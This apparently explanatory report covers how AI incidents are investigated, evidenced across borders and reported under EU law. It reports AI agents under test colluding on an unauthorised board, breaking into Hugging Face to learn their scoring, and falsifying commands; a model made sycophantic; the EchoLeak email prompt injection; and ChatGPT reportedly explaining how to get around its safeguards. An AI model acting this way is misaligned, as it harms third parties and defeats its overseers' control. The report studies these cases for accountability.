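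PIRG tested what model providers ask developers before giving them access. According to Landymore, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked no substantive vetting questions, while Anthropic asked what the testers planned to build and whether it was for minors. The testers then built a chatbot that imitated an AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, taking less than 15 minutes each time. Google forbids developers to use its models in products for minors, but PIRG found at least five toys online whose sellers claimed to use Google's Gemini.

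In *AI chatbots aren't for kids* (Park, 2026), PIRG's president argues that AI companies should not be able to outsource child safety to third parties that the public knows nothing about. OpenAI replied to the March report that its rules bind every developer, that it acts against violations, and that it runs classifiers to protect minors. Asking developers at sign-up whether their product is for children would give the provider a list of those who say yes, though a dishonest developer could lie. The provider could watch those accounts more closely and contact them when it learns of a problem. RJ Cross, who co-wrote the PIRG report, said she would want such a list if she ran an AI company.

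Switching models can help if the new one suits the job better, but it can also replace one failure with another, because a builder writes its instructions and filters around a particular model's behavior. The original provider also stops receiving the product's traffic, so after 14 November OpenAI would no longer have been able to tell from FoloToy's account whether the bear had improved.

### When people depend on the service

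Suspending a teddy bear is easy to defend because children can manage without it for a week, though the loss is not always trivial. Murray and colleagues mention Moxie, an $800 companion robot whose maker lost its funding and suddenly shut down, which could leave a child without a companion.

The clinic in Porto is a harder case. Suppose its chatbot answers 2,000 patients a day and gives dangerous advice to one in 10,000. Suspending the Lisbon company's account for five days would prevent, on average, one dangerous answer and turn away 10,000 patients. If the clinic has staff to answer the phone, the suspension may be worthwhile. If the chatbot is the only way to reach a nurse at night, the suspension could harm a patient with chest pain. The model provider is unlikely to know which is true. The clinic knows, but it may have no contract with the provider.

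The builder can usually act more precisely than the model provider. It could switch off medical questions and keep the booking system running, or show every patient who mentions chest pain an emergency number in place of the model's answer. A model provider that finds a fault in such a service could therefore contact the builder first and set a short deadline. It would suspend the account immediately only if the danger is grave or the builder doesn't respond. For this to work, the builder needs a contact who answers at weekends. The builder should also choose and test a second model in advance, so that a suspension doesn't force it to switch to one without knowing how it handles chest pain.

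## Reconstructing what went wrong

A quick fix can destroy the evidence of the fault. Suppose the patient in Porto believed the chatbot, decided to wait until Monday and had a heart attack on Sunday. Twelve days later, her daughter complains to the clinic. If the Lisbon company rewrites its system prompt that afternoon and keeps no copy of the old one, nobody can test whether the old prompt led to the chatbot's answer. The builder should therefore copy everything before changing anything, unless the danger is so great that it must switch the chatbot off at once.

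### From the complaint to the replay

The builder first turns off automatic deletion of its own logs, saves the prompt, code and filters as they ran that morning, and asks the daughter for screenshots. It also asks the model provider to keep its copy of the exchange, which may otherwise be deleted within a month. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that companies keep complete logs for a default period and extend it when an incident needs more investigation. Sidhu and colleagues would also preserve organisational records, such as design changes after launch, documented safeguards and approvals. These could show that a nurse had objected to a line added to the prompt in March, when a technical log might show only that someone added it.

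The builder also needs the exact, dated model version, because the model name in an API call may be an alias that the provider can point at a newer version at any time. The settings matter too, especially the *temperature*, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word.

The builder then recovers what the model read. The system prompt is easy to find if the company keeps old versions. The retrieved documents are harder to recover, because the clinic may have replaced its leaflet on chest pain since the incident, and the same search might now pick a different leaflet. Storing the whole request as the application sent it is much safer than rebuilding it from parts.

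Once the builder has the request, it matches its own log entry to the provider's record. This is simple with the ID of the API call. Without it, the two companies have to compare account, time and length, and small differences can make the match harder. In summer, a message logged at 9:14 in Lisbon appears as 8:14 in a log that uses universal time. The application may also have resent the request after a timeout and shown only the second answer. The match can end the investigation immediately. If the provider's record contains a careful answer but the patient's screenshot shows a careless one, the fault lies in the builder's software.

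If the two agree, the builder replays the exchange. It sends the same request to the same model version many times, then changes one thing and sends it again.

### Three kinds of cause

Before running a replay, an investigator needs some idea of what to change. Ezell and colleagues offer a framework for this, adapted from methods for studying human error in fields such as aviation. They wrote it for AI agents, but much of it also fits a simple chatbot. They treat an incident as the end of a chain of causes, which they sort into three groups.

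*System factors* are features of the AI system that stay the same from one use to the next: training data and feedback, training methods, the system prompt, and the scaffolding. An example is OpenAI's GPT-4o update of 25 April 2025, which made the model flatter its users. OpenAI suspected that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have combined to cause the problem, so even the model's developer could not be certain of the cause.

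*Contextual factors* are specific to the particular use, such as a vague task, an unavailable tool or wrong information (for example, a leaflet that is five years out of date). *Cognitive errors* are visible flaws in how the system handled the task. Ezell and colleagues divide them into errors of observation, understanding, decision-making and action, and stress that these labels describe behaviour and do not assume a human-like mind.

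In the clinic case, the four labels suggest four different failures, all of which would give the patient the same appointment. The model may have missed the patient's earlier mention of a heart condition. It may have registered the condition but not connected it with a tight chest. It may have made the connection and still followed the prompt's instruction to offer an appointment. Or it may have selected emergency care and then called the booking tool by mistake.

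EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a malicious email extract private data. From public information, Ezell and colleagues could not determine whether Copilot had failed to recognise the hidden instructions as hostile or had recognised them and complied anyway. A record of the model's reasoning could help distinguish the two, although the written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the answer.

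The groups overlap, and Ezell and colleagues accept that an investigator may put one factor in two of them. When an application runs on another company's model, the builder writes the system prompt and the scaffolding, while the provider trains the model. "System factors" therefore covers the work of two companies that may each prefer to blame the other.

### The records to keep

Ezell and colleagues separate what should go into an incident report from the more sensitive material that developers and deployers should keep and show to investigators on request. The last column below applies their list to the clinic.

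| Records | In the report | Kept for investigators | Who would hold them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted or non-sensitive extracts | All inputs and outputs of the model and the software around it, with times and anonymised user and session IDs | The builder; the model provider for a limited time |
| System documentation | Exact model and system version, public documentation, non-sensitive settings | Training methods and data, test results, a log of changes for each version | The provider for the model; the builder for the application |
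| Tool information | Each tool's identity, version and powers | What the model asked the tool to do, what came back, errors, and the tool's state before, during and after | The builder, the clinic or the tool's owner |

They also want companies to prepare secure access for investigators, on site or through a special API, to the same model version and runtime environment as in the incident. For riskier uses, such as helping people with financial decisions, they suggest longer storage even when nobody has reported a problem. The case for longer storage seems at least as strong for a chatbot that answers questions about chest pain.

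The obvious drawback is the loss of privacy, and Ezell and colleagues concede that a full investigation may be impossible under zero data retention. They also found no secure system for sharing such records between organisations, and expected that regulators might lack the expertise to analyse them.

### A replay with invented numbers

Suppose the Lisbon company has everything it needs. It runs the patient's exchange 200 times in each of three set-ups. A doctor then marks the dangerous answers without knowing which set-up produced them.

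| Model version | System prompt | Bad answers in 200 runs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 18 | 9% |
| Original | None | 2 | 1% |
| Newer | Original | 0 | 0% |

The first two rows differ only in the prompt. If the prompt made no difference, each of the 20 bad answers would be about equally likely to fall in either row, and a split at least as uneven as 18 to 2 would occur roughly once in 2,500 tries. Chance is therefore a poor explanation, and something in the prompt raises the rate of bad answers. The test can't show which line is responsible, because the company removed them all at once. It could now restore them one at a time, starting with the instruction to offer an appointment.

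The first and third rows differ only in the model version. The same prompt that produced 18 bad answers on the old version produced none on the new one, so the prompt is dangerous in combination with a particular model. The builder's prompt and the provider's old version both contributed, so each company can truthfully point to the other. Either company could have prevented most of the bad answers, which is a good reason to look for more than one kind of cause.

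None of this proves what caused the answer the patient read. At these rates, about eight in nine bad answers would not have occurred without the prompt, but hers might have occurred anyway.

The newer version could still fail occasionally, even though it gave no bad answers in 200 trials. If it gave a bad answer with probability *p* each time, the chance of 200 good answers in a row would be (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰, which is about 5% at *p* = 1.5%. A true rate of 1.5% could therefore produce a clean run now and then, but higher rates are hard to believe. The *rule of three* approximates the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after *n* trials with no failures as 3/*n*, which here is 3/200, or 1.5%.

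If ten patients a day ask about chest pain in this way, a rate of 1.5% would mean about one bad answer a week. The company would need about 30,000 clean runs to bring the limit down to one in 10,000. Those runs would still test only this exchange, and not, for example, one where a patient describes a "heavy" chest and mentions her age. The results also don't show that upgrading the model is better than removing the prompt, since the difference between 2 in 200 and 0 in 200 could be chance.

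### What defeats a replay

Randomness alone can mislead a builder who replays a request only a few times. If the true failure rate is 9%, five replays would all come out fine 62% of the time, and the company might tell the clinic that it could not reproduce the problem. Setting the temperature to zero does not fully solve this, because hosted models can still vary slightly from call to call, and the patient's answer came from a model running with its normal settings.

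The model may also have changed. Ezell and colleagues ask for the exact version in every report, partly because a replay depends on it. An investigator who had written down only "GPT-4o" in April 2025 would not have known whether the update that made the model flatter users was running. A provider can also change the filters around a model without changing the version name. Once a provider retires a version, the builder can test only its successor. In the example above, the successor would have given 200 good answers and wrongly reassured the builder.

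Missing context also makes a replay unreliable. If the application had cut the patient's heart condition from the conversation before sending it to the model, replaying the full transcript would test an input the model never received. Conversely, a builder who logs only the patient's last message leaves out the earlier turns that shaped the answer.

Tools are the hardest part to replay. The clinic's calendar has changed since that morning, and 200 live replays might book 200 appointments. The builder can connect the model to an imitation calendar that returns the recorded replies, but this works only while the model makes the same requests as before. If it requests Tuesday's schedule and the record covers only Monday, the imitation calendar cannot return an accurate reply. This is why Ezell and colleagues want companies to record a tool's state as well as the calls to it.

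### METR at OpenAI, July and August 2026

Outside investigators rarely see such records. One exception followed a July 2026 incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI gave access to two staff members of METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three published their findings on 26 August as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

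METR's team worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. The original plan was for two. By the end, the team had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions with their unedited reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had set up without permission. It also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

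The team used these records to establish the main course of events. Roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were communicating on the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim was apparently to learn how the test would be scored. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task but carried on. An estimated 30–40% of the test's target programs could not be solved in the permitted way, which pushed agents towards cheating.

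The team nearly worked from a misleading sample. After its second visit, it had about 285 transcripts and no direct way to tell what was missing. So it picked messages from the board at random and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. It found no author for most of the messages. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. On the third visit, OpenAI supplied a much fuller set, and the team could attribute 99 of 100 sampled messages to an agent in it with at least reasonable confidence. The team could run this check only because the board provided a second record of the same events. A builder's log can expose gaps in the provider's log in the same way.

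Most transcripts lacked a little of the agent's activity, and none included times for individual actions, so the team had to estimate them. At least 96 transcripts contained commands that the agents had falsified. The falsifications the team found were small and obvious tests, but the team could not rule out subtler ones.

The team also had far more transcript text than it could read, so it relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to search and summarise it. About 5% of the agents in the incident had run on the same model. METR reports that the model was often biased towards the agent whose transcript it was reading, and that some of its errors went unnoticed for a while. The detailed findings on motive are therefore less reliable than the overall sequence of events. For example, the model labelled 97 of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour as interested in the scoring system,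 but nobody had time to check the labels carefully.

The team could not replay the incident because about 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had since deactivated and encrypted. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. That left the system factors largely unexplored. One researcher mentioned that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they took orders from each other, but the terms of the investigation did not allow the team to pursue this. The terms limited the investigation to seven agreed questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July. These did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern or whether OpenAI's safeguards worked.

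OpenAI could also redact any non-public information, although METR says this removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the report notes it. Commenters on the LessWrong forum objected to the narrow scope of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, and one argued that no other industry would call such a report independent. METR acknowledges that it worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its drafting choices. That is a weakness, but a report from OpenAI alone would have been weaker, and OpenAI did supply more data when METR showed that the sample was inadequate.

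Anthropic has since agreed to broader terms for incidents in which its Claude models reached real systems during security tests. It gave METR an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees who may share confidential information. The case also shows why a first diagnosis should be treated with caution. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as mainly a failure of test set-up and operations, the news site Forkast reported. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* still attributes them partly to operational security, but adds two problems with the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions. In the framework's terms, Anthropic first blamed the context and later added faults in the system itself.

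### When no company holds the whole record

OpenAI had unusual advantages in investigating its own incident. It had trained the models, launched the agents and stored their transcripts, so it could give METR most of the evidence from its own records. The injured party, Hugging Face, was a technology company with its own logs. According to OpenAI (2026), outside advisers including the security firm CrowdStrike helped it check the agents' actions in both companies' networks. The two companies' records agree on at least one important date. Hugging Face reported that it cut off access on 13 July, and the transcripts METR read support this.

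In the clinic case, no single company could give METR access to all the evidence, because it is split between Lisbon, the United States and a hospital in Porto. The hospital has no reason to know that a language model was involved. Each holder would have to agree to share its part, or an authority would need the legal power to demand it.

The builder still has one advantage that METR lacked. As long as the provider keeps selling the same model version, the Lisbon company can run all 600 replays itself, without anyone's permission, for a modest fee. It can then discover that its prompt makes the answer worse and fix the prompt that day. But it cannot learn why the prompt affected the old model so strongly, because that depends on the training, which only the provider can examine.

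## Getting evidence and warnings across a border

If a prosecutor in Porto opens a case after the patient's heart attack, a Portuguese court can order the clinic and the Lisbon company to hand over their records, but it can't search a company's servers in the United States. The prosecutor can ask the model provider directly, ask the US government for help, or use one of two newer kinds of order that go straight to the company. Legislators wrote these rules mainly for email, phone and storage companies, so it is often unclear whether the rules cover a company that only processes another business's requests.

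| Route | Typical time | Does it reach a model provider that holds only a business customer's traffic? |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary request | Days or weeks, if the company agrees | For account data, yes; for content, usually only with the customer's consent |
| Mutual legal assistance | About ten months | Yes, if the content still exists |
| Order under a US CLOUD Act agreement | No standard limit, but no second government has to review each order | Probably, but only for countries with an agreement |
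| EU production order | Ten days, or eight hours in an emergency | Doubtful for a plain API, and the customer normally comes first |

### Routes for police and prosecutors

A voluntary request can be as simple as a form on the company's website. The US Stored Communications Act, a privacy law from 1986, limits what the company may send back. With some exceptions, it bars companies that carry, store or process communications for the public from disclosing the content, but it lets them give foreign police account details such as a customer's name and login times. These details would hardly help the prosecutor in Porto, who already knows that the Lisbon company was a customer. But the Act also allows disclosure with the customer's consent, so she could have the Lisbon company ask for its own records. That is probably the quickest way to get the exchange, if the provider still has it.

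The traditional route is mutual legal assistance, in which one government collects evidence for another under a treaty. The request goes through Portugal's central authority to the US Department of Justice, whose lawyers check it against American legal standards. A US prosecutor then asks a judge for a warrant or an order, the company gives the data to the American authorities, and they send it to Portugal. A review group set up by President Obama estimated in 2013 that requests to the United States took about ten months on average.

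This route can get evidence from a model provider as easily as from a bank, since US judges can order either to produce it. But ordinary API logs last about 30 days, so someone has to get them preserved first. Under the Budapest Convention, a cybercrime treaty that Portugal, Canada and the United States have all joined, one country can ask another to preserve stored data for at least 60 days to allow time for the full request. In *Your ChatGPT Conversations Are Not Private*, the Canadian lawyer Lee (2026) describes a similar procedure within Canada. An officer who reasonably suspects an offence can demand that a company preserve data, which gives the officer time to ask a judge for a production order. Lee adds that treaties and cross-border rules can slow police down when the company is foreign.

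The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, requires companies covered by the Stored Communications Act to hand over data they control when a US authority has a valid order, wherever the data are stored. A US warrant can therefore reach the Lisbon company's content even if it is on a server in Europe. The Act also lets the US government sign agreements under which foreign authorities send orders directly to American companies. The agreement with the United Kingdom took effect in 2022 and the one with Australia in 2024. Talks with the EU and Canada had produced no agreement by 2025, and without one the prosecutor in Porto has to use mutual legal assistance.

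An order under the British agreement must concern a serious crime and target a specific person, account or device. For API traffic, the account belongs to the Lisbon company and contains every patient's messages. To avoid collecting them all, the order would need to include the API call's ID or at least its exact time.

Courts have not settled whether the Stored Communications Act covers language models. The Act applies to services for sending messages and to services that store or process data for the public, and an API looks like the latter. But in December 2026 a federal judge in California found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The finding came in a dispute over sealing court documents, so it doesn't settle the question. If higher courts exclude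 chatbots from the Act, model providers will lose their main statutory reason for refusing to give content to foreign police. The CLOUD Act's rule on data stored abroad would not bind them either, because it depends on the same definitions.

The EU's e-Evidence Regulation has applied since 18 August 2026. It lets a judge, or in some cases a prosecutor, in one member state send an order directly to a company's office or legal representative in another. American companies that offer covered services in the EU must also appoint a representative, and orders apply wherever the data is stored. The company has ten days to produce the data, or eight hours in an emergency. A separate preservation order requires the company to keep data for 60 days.

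On paper this is by far the fastest compulsory route, but it may not reach the model provider. The Regulation covers phone, internet and domain name companies, services that let users communicate with each other, and services for which storing data is a defining component. An API that answers a request and deletes its log a month later arguably falls outside these categories, though one that keeps a builder's files and conversations might be covered. The order should also go first to the data controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, which in this case is likely to be the clinic. The prosecutor may instead approach a company that processes data for the controller, but only if she can't identify the controller or if contacting it might harm the investigation.

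Orders for content generally require an offence with a maximum sentence of at least three years. Negligent homicide meets that test in Portugal, but negligently causing a serious injury does not. The prosecutor's access to the chat could therefore depend on whether the patient survived.

### What an AI regulator can obtain

A market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the EU AI Act for AI systems, can't use these criminal procedures. Article 75(3) of the Act gives it another route, and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the wording now in force. An authority that can't finish investigating a high-risk AI system because it can't get information about the underlying general-purpose model can send a reasoned request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. The authority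 must first have made "all appropriate efforts" to obtain the information itself. The AI Office must then supply whatever it considers relevant to the system's compliance within 30 days.

Article 75(3) applies only to high-risk systems. A chatbot that only books appointments is probably not high-risk, although one that sorts patients by urgency might be. The article covers "information related to the general-purpose AI model", which clearly includes test results and a model's version history, but a log of one patient's call is harder to fit under those words. The AI Office also decides what is relevant. If the authority sends its request 20 days after the exchange, an answer on the last permitted day arrives on day 50, nearly three weeks after an ordinary log has been deleted. Article 75(3) gives no power to have the log preserved in the meantime.

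The AI Office has much stronger powers over some other systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added Article 75a to the AI Act in July, which lets the AI Office order a company to retain all the data and documents needed to assess compliance, and to give access to its AI system and explain it. Its inspectors can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. If a company ignores a binding request for information, the AI Office can impose payments of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day of delay.

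These powers cover AI systems whose model and application come from the same provider or corporate group, and systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine. Exceptions include AI in products that fall under EU safety laws and systems that banks or police forces provide. ChatGPT is an obvious candidate, since OpenAI makes both the model and the application. The clinic's chatbot is not covered, because a Lisbon company built it on someone else's model.

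The strongest powers therefore apply where one company already holds most of the evidence. When two companies hold it, the national authority can use its ordinary powers against the Lisbon company, but it depends on Article 75(3) for evidence about the model. Under Article 75a, a national authority that suspects a breach by one of the covered systems can ask the AI Office to investigate, but the AI Office may take up to four months to say whether it will act. The AI Office may use what it collects only for the purposes of the AI Act, which seems to rule out passing the records to a prosecutor or to the patient's family for a lawsuit.

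### Privacy, confidentiality and trade secrets

Even a willing model provider may hesitate to share the patient's messages. They are health data, which EU law protects strictly, and a provider that processes them for a customer can generally disclose them only if the customer instructs it to or the law requires it. An instruction from the clinic, passed on by the Lisbon company, removes much of the difficulty. The patient can also ask the clinic for a copy of her data, and the clinic normally has a month to answer.

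Contracts often promise confidentiality as well, and a log search may turn up other people's conversations. In a US copyright case over ChatGPT, a judge ordered OpenAI to give newspaper companies 20 million user logs, with identifying details removed and a protective order restricting their use. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reported that she rejected OpenAI's privacy objection because of those two safeguards. Earlier in the case, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), she had ordered the company to keep all ChatGPT outputs, including those that users wanted to delete. A court can evidently stop the deletion of logs, but an order that broad keeps millions of private conversations to save a few, and the Porto case needs only one conversation.

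The patient's family may also be able to get evidence through the American courts. Section 1782 of the US judicial code lets a federal judge order a person or company in the judge's district to provide evidence for a lawsuit abroad. The judge can refuse or narrow the request. The provider would probably object that the Stored Communications Act forbids giving content to private litigants, so the Act's unsettled status matters to the family as well.

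Trade secrets are a bigger obstacle when an investigator asks how the provider trained the model. Article 78 of the AI Act requires authorities to protect confidential information they obtain, including under Article 75(3). A specific question is often enough, such as whether this model version gave reassuring answers about chest pain more often than the next one. The provider can answer that without revealing its training data. When an investigator needs the underlying documents, inspecting them on the provider's premises exposes less than sending copies abroad.

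### Tumbler Ridge: a warning that OpenAI did not send

A provider may also notice danger in its traffic before anyone is hurt and have to decide whether to warn police in another country. OpenAI faced that decision in June 2025 over a ChatGPT user in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. ChatGPT is OpenAI's own application, so the company dealt with her directly rather than through an application builder.

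The user, Jesse Van Rootselaar, had repeatedly described scenarios of gun violence, and OpenAI flagged and banned her account. Employees discussed whether to call the police, but the company decided against it, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026). She opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT. On 10 February 2026, aged 18, she killed her mother and younger half-brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at her former school, and then herself. OpenAI said after the shooting that her activity had not reached its threshold for a referral, which was then a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others.

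British Columbia alleges that OpenAI's reviewers recommended alerting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and that chief executive Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders overruled them. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) notes that this claim relies on whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. No court has tested the claim.

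Canadian ministers soon met OpenAI's representatives, and Unpublished's *Privacy commissioner to release results of investigation into OpenAI's ChatGPT* (2026) describes heavy criticism of the company from the country's leaders. OpenAI widened its criteria for contacting police and told the Canadian government that it would have reported the account under the new criteria. In the spring, Altman wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted police.

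In June the federal government introduced Bill C-34, an online safety bill that would require chatbot companies to act "responsibly". It would also establish crisis protocols for cases of self-harm, suicide or violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026). British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted, The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026) reported. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), a statement on the bill's effects on constitutional rights, reached the House of Commons in October. It lists the right against unreasonable search or seizure among those the bill engages.

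### The dispute over the chat logs

The victims and their families filed dozens of lawsuits in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters. In September OpenAI asked the court to dismiss them so that they could be heard in British Columbia. It argued that the witnesses and records are in the province and that the evidence would be easier to compel there (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). Days later the province filed its own suit in California. Sharma said it did so because OpenAI had decided in the United States not to make a report. She also said that OpenAI had refused to give the province the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). The province wants damages and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence.

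British Columbia's privacy commissioner also ordered OpenAI to produce documents. On 27 October the commissioner's office, the OIPC, announced that the company was challenging the order, and The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked the province's Supreme Court to review it. So nearly nine months after the shooting, a regulator where the harm happened was still trying to get the company's documents. OpenAI's September filings had told a Californian court that evidence is easier to compel in British Columbia, but they concerned local witnesses and records rather than OpenAI's own, so they are compatible with its resisting the order.

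On 3 December the California judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, refused to keep the chat logs sealed. OpenAI had cited the RCMP's investigation, British Columbia's privacy law and the Stored Communications Act. Corley answered that neither the RCMP nor the province had asked for secrecy, and that more than a month had passed without anyone in British Columbia asserting a privacy interest. She ordered the logs released on 8 December, with narrow redactions that included conversations about weapons and explosives.

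In a less redacted version of its motion to dismiss, made public on 7 December, OpenAI says that ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times. It also says that her use fell by more than 90% after she complained about the newer model and said she would switch to another AI tool. The magazine Mother Jones had reported that ChatGPT told her how to get around its safeguards and called an ammunition device she had 3D-printed "super cute". These accounts could both be accurate, because ChatGPT could have refused many requests and still given harmful answers to others. The court has not yet ruled on the motion or decided whether OpenAI owed the victims anything.

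### Should a provider have a duty to warn?

In the motion, OpenAI denies having a psychotherapist's "special duty to warn", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). California's Supreme Court established that duty in 1976 in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, which requires a therapist whose patient seriously threatens an identifiable person to take reasonable steps to protect that person. OpenAI makes a similar argument in Florida, where a woman sued it over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company says it could not have known what the gunman planned.

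The analogy with therapists is weak in some respects. A therapist has training, has met the patient and usually knows whether he has a history of violence, while a reviewer at OpenAI sees only text, which may be a threat, a novel or a sick joke. The *Tarasoff* duty also depends on an identifiable victim, and someone who describes shootings in general may never name one.

Most warnings would also be wrong, because so few users plan attacks. If a service had 100 million users, 100 of them planning an attack, and its reviewers recognised 80 of those and wrongly flagged one in 10,000 of everyone else, police would receive about 10,080 warnings. Fewer than 1% would be real, and some of the rest would bring armed officers to the homes of people who were writing fiction or already in distress. People in crisis might stop confiding in a chatbot, or move to one that monitors less. Many users already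 resent having their conversations read. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action over outside companies' access to conversations. *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice* (Kitson, 2026) presents the whole dispute as a conflict between reporting threats and keeping users' confidences.

The case for a duty to warn is that OpenAI's systems had already flagged the account and its employees had looked at the conversations. If the whistleblowers are right, some employees wanted to call the police. At that point, a warning would have taken only one phone call and exposed only one person's messages. The ban alerted no one in Canada and didn't keep her off ChatGPT. OpenAI's 1,800 refusals also slightly support a duty. They suggest that the safeguards often worked, but also that the system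 repeatedly detected something wrong, though a refusal is automatic and may never reach a human reviewer.

Nobody can be sure that a call would have saved the victims, though British Columbia claims in its lawsuit that it could have. The attack came about eight months after the ban, and the RCMP said afterwards that officers had been to the family's home several times over mental health concerns. Police who already knew her might have taken the warning more seriously, or might have filed it without acting.

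A narrow duty seems easier to defend than either extreme. It would begin only when a human reviewer concludes that a threat is credible, so careful reviewers would exclude most of the 10,000 false alarms in the example. It should probably not require the danger to be imminent, since a person can spend months preparing an attack. Its serious drawback is that it depends on what the provider knows, so providers would have an incentive to avoid it by reviewing less or selling more zero data retention.

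### What an API provider would have lacked

If Van Rootselaar had used another company's chatbot built on OpenAI's model, OpenAI would not have had the user's name or home address, and it probably would not have known that the user was in Canada. At best, it would have had a hashed safety identifier from that company.

The threat would also have been harder to judge, since a writing tool for crime novelists routinely sends violent text. With zero data retention, a reviewer might see that a classifier had flagged a request as violent but have no conversation to share with the police.

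Even a provider sure of the danger would not know which police force to call. The US Stored Communications Act's emergency exception also allows disclosure of content to American authorities but does not mention foreign ones. A cautious provider could call the FBI and ask it to alert the RCMP, but that takes time and still requires knowing that the user is in Canada.

The builder is better placed to warn someone because it can match the call to a customer and may know where that customer lives. In an API case, the provider's first duty should therefore be to tell the builder at once and, where the contract allows, keep the flagged content until the builder answers. If the threat is grave and the builder doesn't respond within hours, the provider should give police what it has, even if that is only the name of the company that can identify the user.

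## Who must report in the European Union

The EU AI Act requires two different kinds of companies to report serious incidents. Under Article 73, an application builder whose product falls into a high-risk category, which the Act calls the provider of a high-risk AI system, must report to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred. Article 55(1)(c) requires the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to report to the AI Office. If a product built in Lisbon on an American model contributes to a death, both companies may have to report the same event, to different offices and by different dates.

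Two lists determine which systems are high-risk. Annex III names uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and emergency patient triage. Annex I names EU product laws, including those on medical devices, lifts and toys, and some of the AI in products covered by those laws counts as high-risk. The chatbot on the clinic's website, which answers questions and books appointments, may well fall under neither list. If so, its builder would have no duty to report under Article 73, even if a patient died.

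### What counts as a serious incident

Under Article 3(49), an incident involving an AI system, or a malfunction of one, is serious if it causes any of these results, directly or indirectly:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

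The list resembles the OECD's but has higher thresholds. It excludes near misses, so if a nurse reads the chat and phones the patient in time, nobody has to report anything.

The Act required the Commission to explain these terms by 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) presented drafts eight weeks late, on 26 September, and invited comments until 7 November. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026. At the end of May 2026 the Commission's page still had only the drafts, and no final version seems to have appeared since. The draft has bracketed dots where some examples should be.

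The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* counts an injury or illness as serious if it threatens life, impairs a bodily function even temporarily, or puts someone in hospital. The draft interprets the fundamental rights criterion much more narrowly and would require a report only for large-scale infringements, such as a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity.

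The system must also have caused the harm. Under the draft, an incident counts as a cause if the harm "in its concrete form" would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it. The cause can be indirect, as in one of the draft's examples, where a system wrongly classifies a patient as low risk and a doctor misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to identify. But the draft excludes harm that results from unexpected errors by the people using the system. If a nurse types the wrong age into a triage tool, the builder could argue that it has nothing to report, at least if it could not have foreseen the mistake.

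The draft never defines "aware", although the outer time limit for every report runs from that moment. On the accompanying draft form, the European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)*, companies enter both the date they detected the incident and the date they became aware that it was reportable, which could be weeks apart. If the clock ran from the later date, a company could gain time by investigating slowly. Under EU guidance on medical devices, from which the draft adapts its list of serious harms, the clock starts on the day the first employee or representative hears of a potentially serious incident. The Commission may intend the same rule here but has not written it down.

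### How the application builder reports

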